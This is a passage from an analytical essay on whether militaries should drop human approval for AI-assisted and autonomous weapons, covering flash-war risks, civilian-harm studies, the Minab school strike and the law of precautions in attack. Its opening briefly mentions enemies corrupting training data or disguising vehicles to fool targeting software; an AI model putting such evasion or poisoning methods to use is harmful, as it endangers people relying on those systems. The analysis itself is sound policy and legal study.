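A gun crew that fires first but hits a decoy loses the duel and reveals its position. ARI, which wants a legal minimum of five seconds for human decisions, accepts that the side with the faster decision loop has a structural advantage. But it also warns that image-recognition software can get worse, with no sign that it has, when conditions differ from its training data. A model trained on overhead pictures of Houston would not work well in Russia or Germany, where the landscape differs. An enemy can make this worse by corrupting the training data or disguising its vehicles to fool the software. The argument that an army must drop human approval to compete is about capable enemies, who are best able to do this.

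The Cipher Brief contributor concedes that "we do not yet trust the systems enough to take [people] out" of the loop. He says the evidence that would justify trust doesn't exist for most of the autonomous systems that the Pentagon is fielding or considering. If he is right, the argument for speed fails for those systems until somebody tests them.

Fear of a rival may also push countries to adopt the machines while people still overrate them. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a cycle in which people overrate a new technology at first and so stop looking for its errors. Later, the technology may improve faster than its reputation, and people trust it too little. A country that rushes to delegate before its rival is likely to do so in the early period, when its officers are least inclined to check for errors.

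### What China and Russia are known to do

Most of the public evidence on China concerns what officers write and what the PLA wants to buy. Kania found PLA authors more willing than American officials to discuss taking people out of the loop, but found no consensus among them. She thought the PLA was unlikely to move to full autonomy soon. Its leaders prefer to centralise decisions, and its commanders have used new communications to bypass the chain of command and direct small units themselves. Commanders who distrust their junior officers may also distrust machines. Kania adds that this distrust could instead make full autonomy more appealing, if commanders come to see AI as a way to bypass their subordinates.

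Her report is nine years old, and the PLA has since become a large customer for military AI. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, for AI uses including command, surveillance and targeting. The requests show what the PLA hopes to have, and software that recommends targets can still leave approval to an officer. Chinese experts are also less confident than the singularity writers. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* uses 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 to describe the difficulties they see in developing and fielding the technology.

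Some of the fear is circular. PLA researchers closely followed the Pentagon's plans for AI and autonomy and studied Deep Green, an American project of the 2000s meant to "keep the enemy firmly inside our decision cycle". American writers now cite the PLA's talk of a singularity as a reason to hurry.

Russia's practice is harder to judge. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that Russia was using a small attack drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets using onboard AI. This is an enemy's account of the drone's abilities, and it doesn't show how often Russian crews let it choose targets. Even if they often do, the reason could be jamming, as it is on the Ukrainian side. So there is evidence that both rivals want the option of delegating, and some evidence that Russia has used it. No public evidence shows that either has given up human approval as a general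 practice, or that it won engagements by doing so.

### Flash wars

The best-known objection to matching a rival's speed is that two fast forces could start or widen a war by accident. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at CNAS, calls this a "flash war" in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). Like White, he is thinking of the sudden "flash crashes" that automated trading can cause. Suppose a patrol drone turns sharply towards an enemy ship to avoid a storm. The ship's software classifies the turn as an attack and fires, the other drones in the patrol return fire, and a second ship joins in. Each machine has followed its rules, and the shooting may be over before an admiral hears of it.

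Regulators responded to flash crashes by installing circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a share when its price moves too fast. Scharre points out that battlefields have none. An exchange can halt every trader at once because they all trade through it, but no one has that kind of control over two opposing navies.

The analogy has limits, because ships cannot move in microseconds as prices can. A clash between drones over open sea might destroy a few dozen machines and then stop because nothing else is in range. The danger would then be how leaders on each side respond, with an hour to work out whether the other side meant it. A clash between cyber weapons could be worse, because an attack that spreads into a nuclear warning network could look like preparation for a first strike.

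Horowitz's 2019 article *When Speed Kills* uses deterrence theory to examine how two features of autonomous weapons, greater speed and less human control, affect arms races, crises and escalation during a war. These features can have opposite effects. If a fast attack can win before the victim responds, each side in a crisis has more reason to strike first and to fear that the other will. But a leader who may be unable to recall his weapons has a reason not to deploy them. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises a talk on the same subject.

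*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by the research institute RAND, describes a wargame about a conventional conflict. The players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and they raised or lowered the systems' autonomy to signal resolve. The speed of these systems then led to unintended escalation. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at recognising when an opponent is trying to de-escalate.

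RAND calls the work exploratory. A single game can show how escalation could happen, but not how likely it is, or whether the same players would have escalated anyway with people approving each shot. The game also suggests that restraint could be difficult, because if giving machines more freedom signals resolve, a government in a crisis may be tempted to do it for show, even when it doesn't need the speed.

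CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a later set of games with a less alarming result. These were crisis simulations from early 2023, designed as a randomised controlled trial, in which players were uncertain how far a rival great power had adopted AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy, and they tended to combine diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools regardless. This counts against the idea that leaders will panic on learning that a rival has better AI. It is weaker evidence about flash wars, because the games tested how people choose a strategy during a crisis, not how autonomous weapons behave once they meet.

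Horowitz's 2026 article warns that there is still too little evidence to settle the matter, particularly for nuclear forces.

### If only one side holds back

Proponents accept some of these dangers but think it would be worse to hold back alone. Hitoshi Nasu and Christopher Korpela, who teach at West Point, argue in CFR's *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate* that a ban would bind only the states that accept it, and that many of those investing most in the weapons would not. Law-abiding countries would then lack a technology that could decide a future war.

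A promise to keep human approval would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for approval. Many loitering munitions, which circle over an area while searching for a target, still need an operator to choose it. T. X. Hammes, in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, calls them "essentially a software upgrade away from autonomy". A country could therefore keep its promise for years and then break it overnight by updating the software.

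Hammes's observation also supports the case for keeping human approval. If a software update can remove the approval step, a country that keeps approval can remove it nearly as fast once its rival does. It can build the autonomous mode, test it, train crews on it and leave it switched off. By waiting, it risks whatever it would lose between the rival's change and its own. Those losses could be large in a surprise attack on the first night of a war, but much smaller in a long war. The preparations also create a problem for the rival, which can see them but can't be sure that the mode is off.

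Horowitz suggests measures that do not require anyone to inspect software, including an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the Cold War agreement that the American and Soviet navies used to avoid dangerous encounters at sea. It would give countries a forum for sharing information about the autonomous systems they deploy. The forum can't stop a government that is determined to cheat, but it might help two governments recognise when an incident was accidental.

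Proponents also say that a slow defender invites attack. That is plausible if the attacker believes he can destroy aircraft and missile batteries before anyone allows them to fire. The remedy is to combine fast defences, which armed forces already have, with shelters and dispersed bases that let a force survive the first strike. It doesn't follow that the defender should also let machines choose targets in the attacker's cities.

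### Defence, battlefield attack and nuclear decisions

In missile defence, competition with an opponent adds little to the case for dropping human approval. A destroyer's crew has the same few seconds to respond even if an enemy officer spent an hour approving the missile.

The claim holds for some battlefield attacks. When two forces are likely to find each other within a few minutes, a minute's delay can lose the fight. If no civilians are near, a commander then has good reason to approve a class of targets in a limited area beforehand, provided the software can recognise them. Finding and reaching a depot far behind the front or a person in a town usually takes much longer than approving the attack, so the rival's speed gives the attacker little reason to skip the review. Hammes himself says that refusing to use autonomous weapons was right in America's long drone hunts for individuals,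 where analysts had days or weeks, and will remain right under those conditions.

A nuclear-armed country whose submarines could retaliate after a first strike does not have to decide how to respond in the half hour a missile can take to cross an ocean. Horowitz argues that the more confident a country is that its forces could survive such a strike, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. In the game, survivable forces raise the slower side's score. A country that fears losing its whole arsenal at once has more incentive to take those risks, and AI could strengthen that incentive by making hidden launchers easier to find.

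The machines would also be least reliable here. Horowitz notes that engineers would have to train a warning system on simulated data, because there have been almost no nuclear attacks to learn from. In 1983 a Soviet warning system that used no AI reported incoming American missiles. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a malfunction and told his superiors so. According to most accounts, even Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after a strike on Moscow, did not leave the decision to a computer. If it detected an attack and the General Staff did not answer, it gave local commanders the authority to launch. The United States, Britain, France and China have said that they will not give AI a part in key decisions about nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control them.

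## Does striking faster win wars or reduce harm?

Rival armies have reason to compete for speed only if it is worth having. The case for dropping human approval therefore depends on its sixth premise, that the engagements a force would lose or delay by waiting for approval affect the outcome of the war or the lives of the people it defends. We can't observe the same war fought at two different speeds, so the evidence comes from comparisons that are easy to misread.

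### What speed can gain

Mobile missile launchers are the best case for striking quickly. According to *Iran is ending the dream of remote-controlled war*, a commentary on the Singaporean news site CNA, when fighters in Iran came out of a bunker to fire a missile, a drone overhead could identify them and alert nearby ships or aircraft, which then fired before the missile launched. Suppose a launcher would otherwise fire once a day for ten days. Destroying it before the first launch stops ten missiles, and destroying it a few minutes after the first launch still stops nine. But if it slips back underground and isn't found again until it has fired eight times, destroying it stops only two. A delay of minutes therefore matters most when the launcher is hard to find a second time. Each missile stopped also saves interceptors, which ran short in this war.

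Speed only helps against launchers that somebody has seen. Short-range missiles on mobile launchers could survive even under constant surveillance, according to the same commentary.

Faster strikes may also protect troops. American planners wanted their first blows to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Iran did respond, with what an Army report calls "the most intense sustained aerial attack targeting US Forces since World War II", according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The attack might have been worse if the Americans had struck more slowly. But soldiers who survived the drone strike at Port Shuaiba told CBS News that nobody had fortified their buildings against drones, although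 Iran was known to have the site on a target list. Thicker walls would have protected them however fast American forces struck Iran.

One of the clearest reported gains from speed is in warning aircrews about threats. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time it took to get this intelligence to crews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 500 km/h covers nearly 170 km in 20 minutes, so the old warnings could reach a crew after it had flown past the danger. The new ones give a pilot time to turn away. A force can speed up these warnings without changing who approves attacks.

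The most ambitious argument for speed is that it saves lives by shortening the war. If a careful force makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 strikes and needs 13,000 strikes to win, it will make 13 serious mistakes. A hastier force that makes two per 1,000 but wins after 5,000 strikes will make only ten. If the hastier force also needs 13,000 strikes, it will make 26. Haste can reduce harm, but only if it ends the war much sooner. Admiral Cooper says the United States achieved its military objectives in Iran in less than forty days.

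### Fifty strikes on Iraq's leaders

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American aircraft made 50 strikes on senior leaders, acting on fresh intelligence about where they were. Human Rights Watch reported in *Off Target* (2003) that none of the strikes killed the leader it was aimed at. Its researchers visited the sites of four strikes, interviewed witnesses and survivors, and counted 42 civilian deaths. Eighteen of the civilians died in the B-1 strike in Baghdad aimed at Saddam Hussein. Another 17 people died in Basra on 5 April, when aircraft tried to kill General Ali Hassan al-Majid, whom American forces captured that August.

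Human Rights Watch put much of the blame on how the military located people. It relied heavily on intercepted satellite phones, whose position it could fix only to within about 100 metres. A circle of that radius is larger than four football pitches, and in a city it contains many houses, so a bomb that lands within a few metres of its aim point can still destroy the wrong one. Striking sooner helps if the leader is about to leave, but only a second source can narrow down the location, and finding one usually takes time.

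The four sites were not a random sample, so their death toll can't be multiplied to estimate the toll of all 50 strikes. The failures were also linked, since the military used the same methods repeatedly. If each strike had independently had even a one in ten chance of success, all 50 would have failed only about once in 200 tries. Supporters could still say the strikes kept Iraq's leaders moving and off the telephone, a benefit that Human Rights Watch did not measure.

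### Planned and unplanned strikes

The leadership strikes were an extreme form of dynamic, or unplanned, targeting. Another Human Rights Watch investigation, *"Troops in Contact"* (2008), studied a wider range of air strikes, in Afghanistan, using field interviews, official statements and other groups' records. It counted at least 116 civilians killed in American and NATO air strikes in 2006, and at least 321 in 2007. Planned strikes rarely harmed civilians, with only one such case found in each year. Nearly all the heavy civilian losses came from strikes arranged at short notice, often to help ground troops under fire.

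Haste may not have caused most of these deaths. If nine strikes in ten were unplanned, for example, they would cause nine-tenths of the harm even if they were no more dangerous than planned ones. A proper comparison needs the number of strikes of each kind and the deaths per strike. Planned and unplanned strikes also happen in different places. Troops often call for help when they are fighting in or near a village, where enemy fighters may be hiding among residents.

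The investigation describes a plausible way for haste to cause harm. Before a planned strike, staff had time to estimate the likely civilian deaths, watch who came and went, and choose a smaller bomb or a different hour. In an emergency, they often skipped some of these steps. But an emergency strike may also save soldiers who would die while the staff completed every check, and counting only civilian deaths leaves those soldiers out.

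### What waiting cost in Afghanistan

Larry Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US military, studied both sides of this trade-off. He and Sarah Sewall led the *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010), which drew on military investigations, operational data and interviews with people who had served in Afghanistan. Lewis returned to the question in *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013). He uses *tactical patience* to mean taking extra time, when troops are not in immediate danger, to confirm a target or find another way of dealing with it.

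The studies found cases in which troops believed they had to fire at once but could have waited. They also found that NATO forces reduced civilian casualties after commanders tightened the rules on air strikes in 2009, with no apparent loss of effectiveness or rise in their own casualties as a result. The public figures below show why the effect on NATO casualties is hard to check. The first column comes from the UN mission in Afghanistan, and the second from iCasualties, an independent website.

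| Year | Civilians killed in air attacks by pro-government forces | Foreign troops who died |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 552 | 295 |
| 2009 | 359 | 521 |
| 2010 | 171 | 711 |

Factors other than restraint help explain why civilian deaths fell by 381 a year and soldiers' deaths rose by 416. The number of foreign troops more than doubled over the same period, they moved into areas that the Taliban held, and roadside bombs caused more than half of their combat deaths. Faster approval of air strikes would seldom have prevented those bombings. Patience was only part of the reason civilian deaths fell, because commanders also told troops to withdraw from some fights or use other weapons.

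Investigations of incidents that killed civilians also give a one-sided sample. They include cases where waiting would have helped, but not cases where troops waited and the enemy escaped and later killed someone. Much of the data is classified, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

Waiting can get people killed. In September 2009, Taliban fighters ambushed American and Afghan troops near the village of Ganjgal, and officers at a nearby headquarters failed to give them the artillery and air support they asked for. Five Americans and several Afghans died. Army investigators blamed negligent leadership at the headquarters rather than the new rules. Lewis's advice would not have applied to men already under fire, but a rule written for calm situations can make a nervous officer hesitate in an emergency.

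Patience may also help to win wars, at least against insurgents. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra et al., 2010) compared Afghan districts with similar histories of violence and estimated that a typical incident in which NATO forces harmed civilians led to about six more violent incidents in an average district over the next six weeks. This comparison is better evidence of cause than a national trend, although the districts may still differ in other ways. The study found no similar lasting effect in Iraq. It is also weak evidence about wars between states, where a missile crew will probably fire whether or not the last strike killed civilians.

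A commander can also wait, collect several reports and still be wrong. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. After 20 hours of fighting, radio intercepts suggested the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his sight.

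The intercepts, the snipers and the machine-gunners all supported the same conclusion, so more reports of the same kind would only have made Ramos more confident. He thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat, although he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at sea or high in the air. His account is one officer's memory of one mistake, but he wishes he had had a better check on what he believed, rather than a faster way to shoot.

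### The school at Minab

The deadliest reported strike of the Iran war hit a planned target. Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 a.m. on 28 February 2026, a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. When the news reached the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab, teachers phoned parents to come and collect their children, according to a reconstruction by AP (2026). One father picked up his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes later. He had offered two young relatives a lift, but they were waiting for their own father. Munitions hit at least five buildings in a walled compound that the school shared with a Revolutionary Guard base.

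Iranian state media put the death toll from the Minab school strike at 168, and early reports such as *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) repeated that number. Airwars, a London group that records civilian harm, later identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, according to Outlook India's *US Strike On Iran School In Minab*. In late November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gave 156 dead, including 120 children. The two lower counts nearly agree, so about 157 can be treated as the best current figure, though there is still no complete public list of names.

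The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that two Tomahawks hit the building and its grounds. President Trump said in the summer, "I don't think it was us," and his administration has not formally accepted responsibility.

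Outdated records are the best-supported explanation. The school building had once belonged to the base. Livingstone reports that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, and by 2018 the site had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An official similarly told AP that military records had identified the school years earlier, but the information never reached the targeting systems.

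The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports a New York Times finding that targeting officials had used satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. But imagery of that age would date from about 2019, when the football pitch had been there for at least a year. Either the imagery was older than reported, or it showed signs of a school that nobody recognised. Newer imagery would have solved the first problem, but the second required somebody to look more carefully.

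Pace is a less certain cause. The officials told Bloomberg that the demand for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets, and that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to several minutes. However, the label had been wrong for years before this time pressure began, so extra time would have saved the school only if somebody had used it to question the label.

The people most likely to do that had mostly gone. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and the team at Central Command, which ran the war, had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because the military had decided not to involve them. Bloomberg reported that it is unclear whether they would have caught the mistake. Having enough reviewers might have spared the school even in a fast campaign,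 while slowing down with only one reviewer might not have.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that nothing in the reporting establishes that software decided by itself to attack a school. According to the officials, some of Central Command's staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts can be true. If staff skipped a check because they thought Maven was doing it, AI contributed to the deaths even if the software worked as designed.

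Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence on a target and looks for reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies.

The same kind of mistake has happened without any of this technology. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The director of the CIA told Congress that his agency had the wrong address for a Yugoslav arms office, and that the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. China has never accepted this explanation. If it is true, outdated data can also get through a human targeting process, even in a campaign that struck far fewer targets a day.

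Speed still mattered because it reduced the chance to learn from mistakes. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. At the first day's pace of about 42 targets an hour, American forces would have struck another 250 in six hours, all chosen from the same database. A slower start would have let the staff look for other outdated labels before American forces had struck most of the targets on the list. Lewis told O'Connor that a military that never checks the results of its AI-assisted operations cannot know whether the software is helping or doing harm.

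The United States, not the enemy, set the deadline for striking this building. It chose the day the war began, and the building was not going to move. Surprise was a good reason to strike many military sites at once, but it does not explain why a building with such an old file had to be included. Leaving it for a second look would have removed one in a thousand targets from the first day's list.

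The Pentagon's findings could change parts of this account, which rests heavily on unnamed officials. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that advisers to Hegseth said they meant to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. It had not appeared by 26 November. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. A White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

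### Did Maven increase civilian harm in Somalia?

Judging whether AI targeting makes civilian deaths more or less common requires evidence from more than one strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars study published with The Intercept, examines Somalia, where American forces had been fighting the armed group al-Shabaab for over a decade. The military brought Maven's image-recognition software there in December 2017. The study concludes that civilian harm increased after AI entered American targeting, and that there is no evidence that AI reduced it.

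The second conclusion is easier to defend than the first. The Pentagon still keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so outsiders can't compare strikes with and without it. They can compare the years before and after Maven, but other things changed too. In March 2017, nine months before the software arrived, Trump reportedly removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who led American special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically".

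The number of strikes rose soon after the rule change. American forces carried out 14 strikes in Somalia in 2016 and 35 in 2017, according to counts in The Intercept and in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). There were 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. The steepest rise, from 2016 to 2017, came almost entirely before Maven was in use.

Deaths per strike would be a fairer measure than total deaths, but the rule change affects that too. Suppose the looser rule doubled civilian deaths from 0.2 to 0.4 per strike, and Maven then brought the figure down to 0.3. A before-and-after comparison would show deaths per strike rising by half, although the software had prevented a quarter of the deaths. Or Maven may have made things worse by finding more people and vehicles to attack under a rule that already allowed too much.

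The numbers are also small. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 99 alleged incidents of civilian harm since 2007 and estimates that 91 to 167 civilians died. That averages about five to nine deaths a year, so a single bad strike can double a year's total. The military has disputed many such claims. In 2019, US Africa Command rejected Amnesty International's findings on civilian deaths and said such allegations could help al-Shabaab. Weeks later, it acknowledged that a 2018 strike had killed two civilians.

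A case from Syria in the same study shows how the software could do harm while working correctly. During the 2019 raid that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged who was in it. Faster detection gave the commander another target but no further information about it.

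### Did the pace bring victory in Iran?

Admiral Cooper's claim of success in under forty days depends on how he described the objectives. He said that American forces had degraded Iran's ability to project power abroad and threaten the region. By that standard he has a case, since those forces had struck more than 13,000 targets and broken much of Iran's air defence. But "degrade" doesn't specify how much weaker Iran's forces had to become. O'Connor reports that nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

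Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks that American leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He told O'Connor that targeting systems help a force find and strike more targets but do not settle whether doing so will achieve what the government wants. Cooper reported in July that the military had mostly exhausted its target list. The war continued, which fits Feldstein's argument.

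Other critics are harsher. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed yet again, even with AI. The historian Phillips O'Brien goes further in *AI And War Is Being Oversold Right Now*, saying that the United States lost the war and used up munitions it could not replace for years. He still expects AI and autonomous systems to dominate future wars, so his objection is that the boasts are premature.

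None of this proves that speed caused the failure. Iran is large and mountainous, it had buried much of its arsenal, and American planners had long assumed that defeating it would take ground troops. A slower air campaign might have done worse by giving Iran time to move its launchers and disperse its commanders. The war is better evidence against the narrower claim that a fast enough air campaign makes up for its extra mistakes by ending the war quickly. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, and the war was still not short.

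The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, a kind of success the Americans had not achieved in Iraq. Speed may have been essential if he was going to be in a known place only briefly. His son replaced him, and Iran kept fighting.

The campaign also did not test what would happen without human approval, since Cooper said people made the final decisions about what to strike and when. If more careful reviews had halved the first day's total, American forces would have needed a second day to reach 1,000 targets. The delay could have mattered for launchers about to fire and leaders about to move. Hitting the fixed sites on the list a day later seems unlikely to have changed a war that was still going on in November.

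## Does the law count speed as a military necessity?

Some of the best-known definitions of military necessity mention speed. In the Hostages case of 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried German generals over the killing of hostages in the Balkans. Its judgment says that a belligerent may, subject to the laws of war, use any amount and kind of force to make the enemy submit "with the least possible expenditure of time, life, and money". The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* refers to defeating the enemy "as quickly and efficiently as possible". The idea goes back at least to the Lieber Code, which Abraham Lincoln issued to the Union army in 1863. The Code says that fighting vigorously is better for humanity because "sharp wars are brief".

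Speed therefore does have a place in military necessity, contrary to what some critics say. But these definitions concern how long it takes to defeat the enemy, not how long a staff takes to strike one target. If a commander doubles the number of buildings he hits each day and the war lasts just as long, he has saved no time in this sense. The campaign against Iran suggests that this may happen.

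Both modern definitions also permit only what the law of war does not forbid. Before the First World War, some German jurists had taught that urgent military need overrides the laws of war, a doctrine called *Kriegsräson*. The Hostages tribunal rejected it, saying that armies must follow the rules "even if it results in the loss of a battle or even a war". In the trial of the arms maker Alfried Krupp, another Nuremberg tribunal said that the laws of war would mean nothing if each side could drop them whenever it thought its situation critical.

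In 1945, a British court in Hamburg heard a plea of necessity from Heinz-Wilhelm Eck, a submarine commander. He had sunk the Greek steamer *Peleus* the year before, and his crew had then fired on the rafts and wreckage the survivors were clinging to. Eck said he had to destroy the debris before enemy aircraft saw it and came looking for him. The judge advocate pointed out that the submarine had stayed for about five hours, when leaving at full speed would have been safer. The court convicted Eck, and a firing squad executed him.

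Necessity carries more weight where a rule makes an exception for it. The Hague Regulations forbid an army to destroy enemy property unless the necessities of war "imperatively" demand it. In late 1944 General Lothar Rendulic, retreating through northern Norway, had his troops burn the region's houses because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him. They did not pursue him as he had feared, but the Hostages tribunal acquitted him on this charge because he had judged honestly on the information he had. That standard protects an officer who makes an honest mistake when deciding quickly.

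### What an attacker has to check

The main duties are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If they are unsure whether someone is a civilian, they must treat him as one, and a similar presumption covers houses, schools and places of worship. They must call off or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain.

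More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, Ukraine, China and Britain. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, so the treaty binds neither side in the war between the United States and Iran. Many of the same duties still apply as customary law, which comes from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war, concluded in a 2005 study that custom requires every state to verify targets and cancel unlawful attacks.

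The United States accepts that it must take feasible precautions, but it does not accept that the protocol's rule on doubt is customary law. Until July 2023, it denied in its manual that the law contained any presumption of civilian status. The manual now requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Britain accepted the protocol's rule with a reservation. It applies the presumption only if substantial doubt remains after the checks, and it says the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

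None of these texts expresses doubt as a percentage, so they do not settle whether a one-in-ten chance of error, the rate reported for Lavender, counts as doubt. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol, even a slight doubt obliges planners to ask for more information and, if necessary, to order further reconnaissance. This takes time, so a force in a hurry will argue that it was not feasible.

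### Can an attacker plead a tempo he chose?

Under the accepted definition, feasible precautions are those that are "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The wording comes from treaty rules on mines and incendiary weapons that bind the United States. Britain and other states use the same wording to interpret Additional Protocol I.

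Proponents of speed can find support in this definition, since lack of time is one of the circumstances. In *Law on the Battlefield*, A. P. V. Rogers, a former head of the British Army's legal service, lists urgency among the factors that affect feasibility. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, in *Out of the Loop* (2013), predicted combat too fast for human operators to keep up with and argued that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves. On this view, an approver who has 20 seconds and uses them well has done everything feasible, even if 20 minutes of checking would have revealed a mistake.

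The difficulty is deciding which moment "at the time" refers to. The approver may have only 20 seconds once the file reaches him. But the duty also binds whoever planned the attack, and a month earlier it was practicable for that person to assign more approvers or spread the strikes over several days. The ICRC's commentary supports this reading, because it requires an attacker to take "the necessary identification measures in good time".

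A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal took a similar view. It said in 2000 that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets, and it called the duty to do everything feasible "high but not absolute". In one case it reviewed, an aircrew was guiding a bomb towards a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia, when a passenger train came into view. The committee thought the officer guiding the bomb had probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react, and it did not blame the crew for that strike. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. The second strike was less urgent, because the bridge would still have been there an hour later. At least ten people died. The committee's members disagreed about whether the second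 attack was reckless, but they agreed that the prosecutor should not open an investigation.

Other parts of international law also limit what a state can gain from an emergency it created. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state can excuse a breach on the ground that events made compliance impossible, but not if its own conduct caused those events. The articles don't settle the targeting question, because they cover excuses for breaching a duty, whereas feasibility determines what the duty requires.

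The main counterargument is that every offensive creates some of its own urgency. A commander who attacks a village at dawn to surprise the enemy has chosen the hour, and his soldiers may then have only moments to identify who is shooting at them. If the law never took a chosen tempo into account, no attacker could plead lack of time, and the reference to military considerations would mean very little. Always accepting it, however, would let a commander reduce his legal duties simply by adding targets to the day's list.

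The more defensible reading lies between these two. A chosen tempo limits what is feasible only if the commander had a military reason for it that justified the added risk to civilians. That reason must apply to each target he hurried, since a need to strike some at once does not justify hurrying the rest.

Suppose a commander wants to strike 240 targets in the first two hours of a war, with four approvers on duty, so each target gets two minutes of review. Thirty of the targets are radars that will move or switch off once the bombing starts, and the other 210 are warehouses and offices. If he strikes only the radars in those two hours, the approvers have 16 minutes for each. If he spreads the other 210 over the next 22 hours, they have 25 minutes for each. He can argue that he needed surprise to hit the radars. To defend two-minute checks on the warehouses and offices, he would have to show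 what he would have lost by striking them later in the day, and why nobody could have checked them before the war.

Several lawyers have emphasised the planning stage. Geoffrey Corn, a former US Army lawyer, argued in 2015 that a sound targeting process is itself one of the precautions that protect civilians. If so, the number of reviewers and the time allowed for each target are part of what the law requires of a commander. Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey, in *The "Need" for Speed* (2024), warn that speeding up targeting with decision-support software puts these precautions at risk. The ICRC has said since 2019 that people must keep control of decisions to use force, and that AI should let them decide at human speed instead of pushing them to machine speed.

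No international court has ruled on whether an attacker can use the speed of combat as a justification when its own plans or software created that speed. Prosecuting an individual officer would also be hard, because the statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a crime to attack civilians intentionally but not, in itself, to fail to take precautions.

### Must a person approve each engagement?

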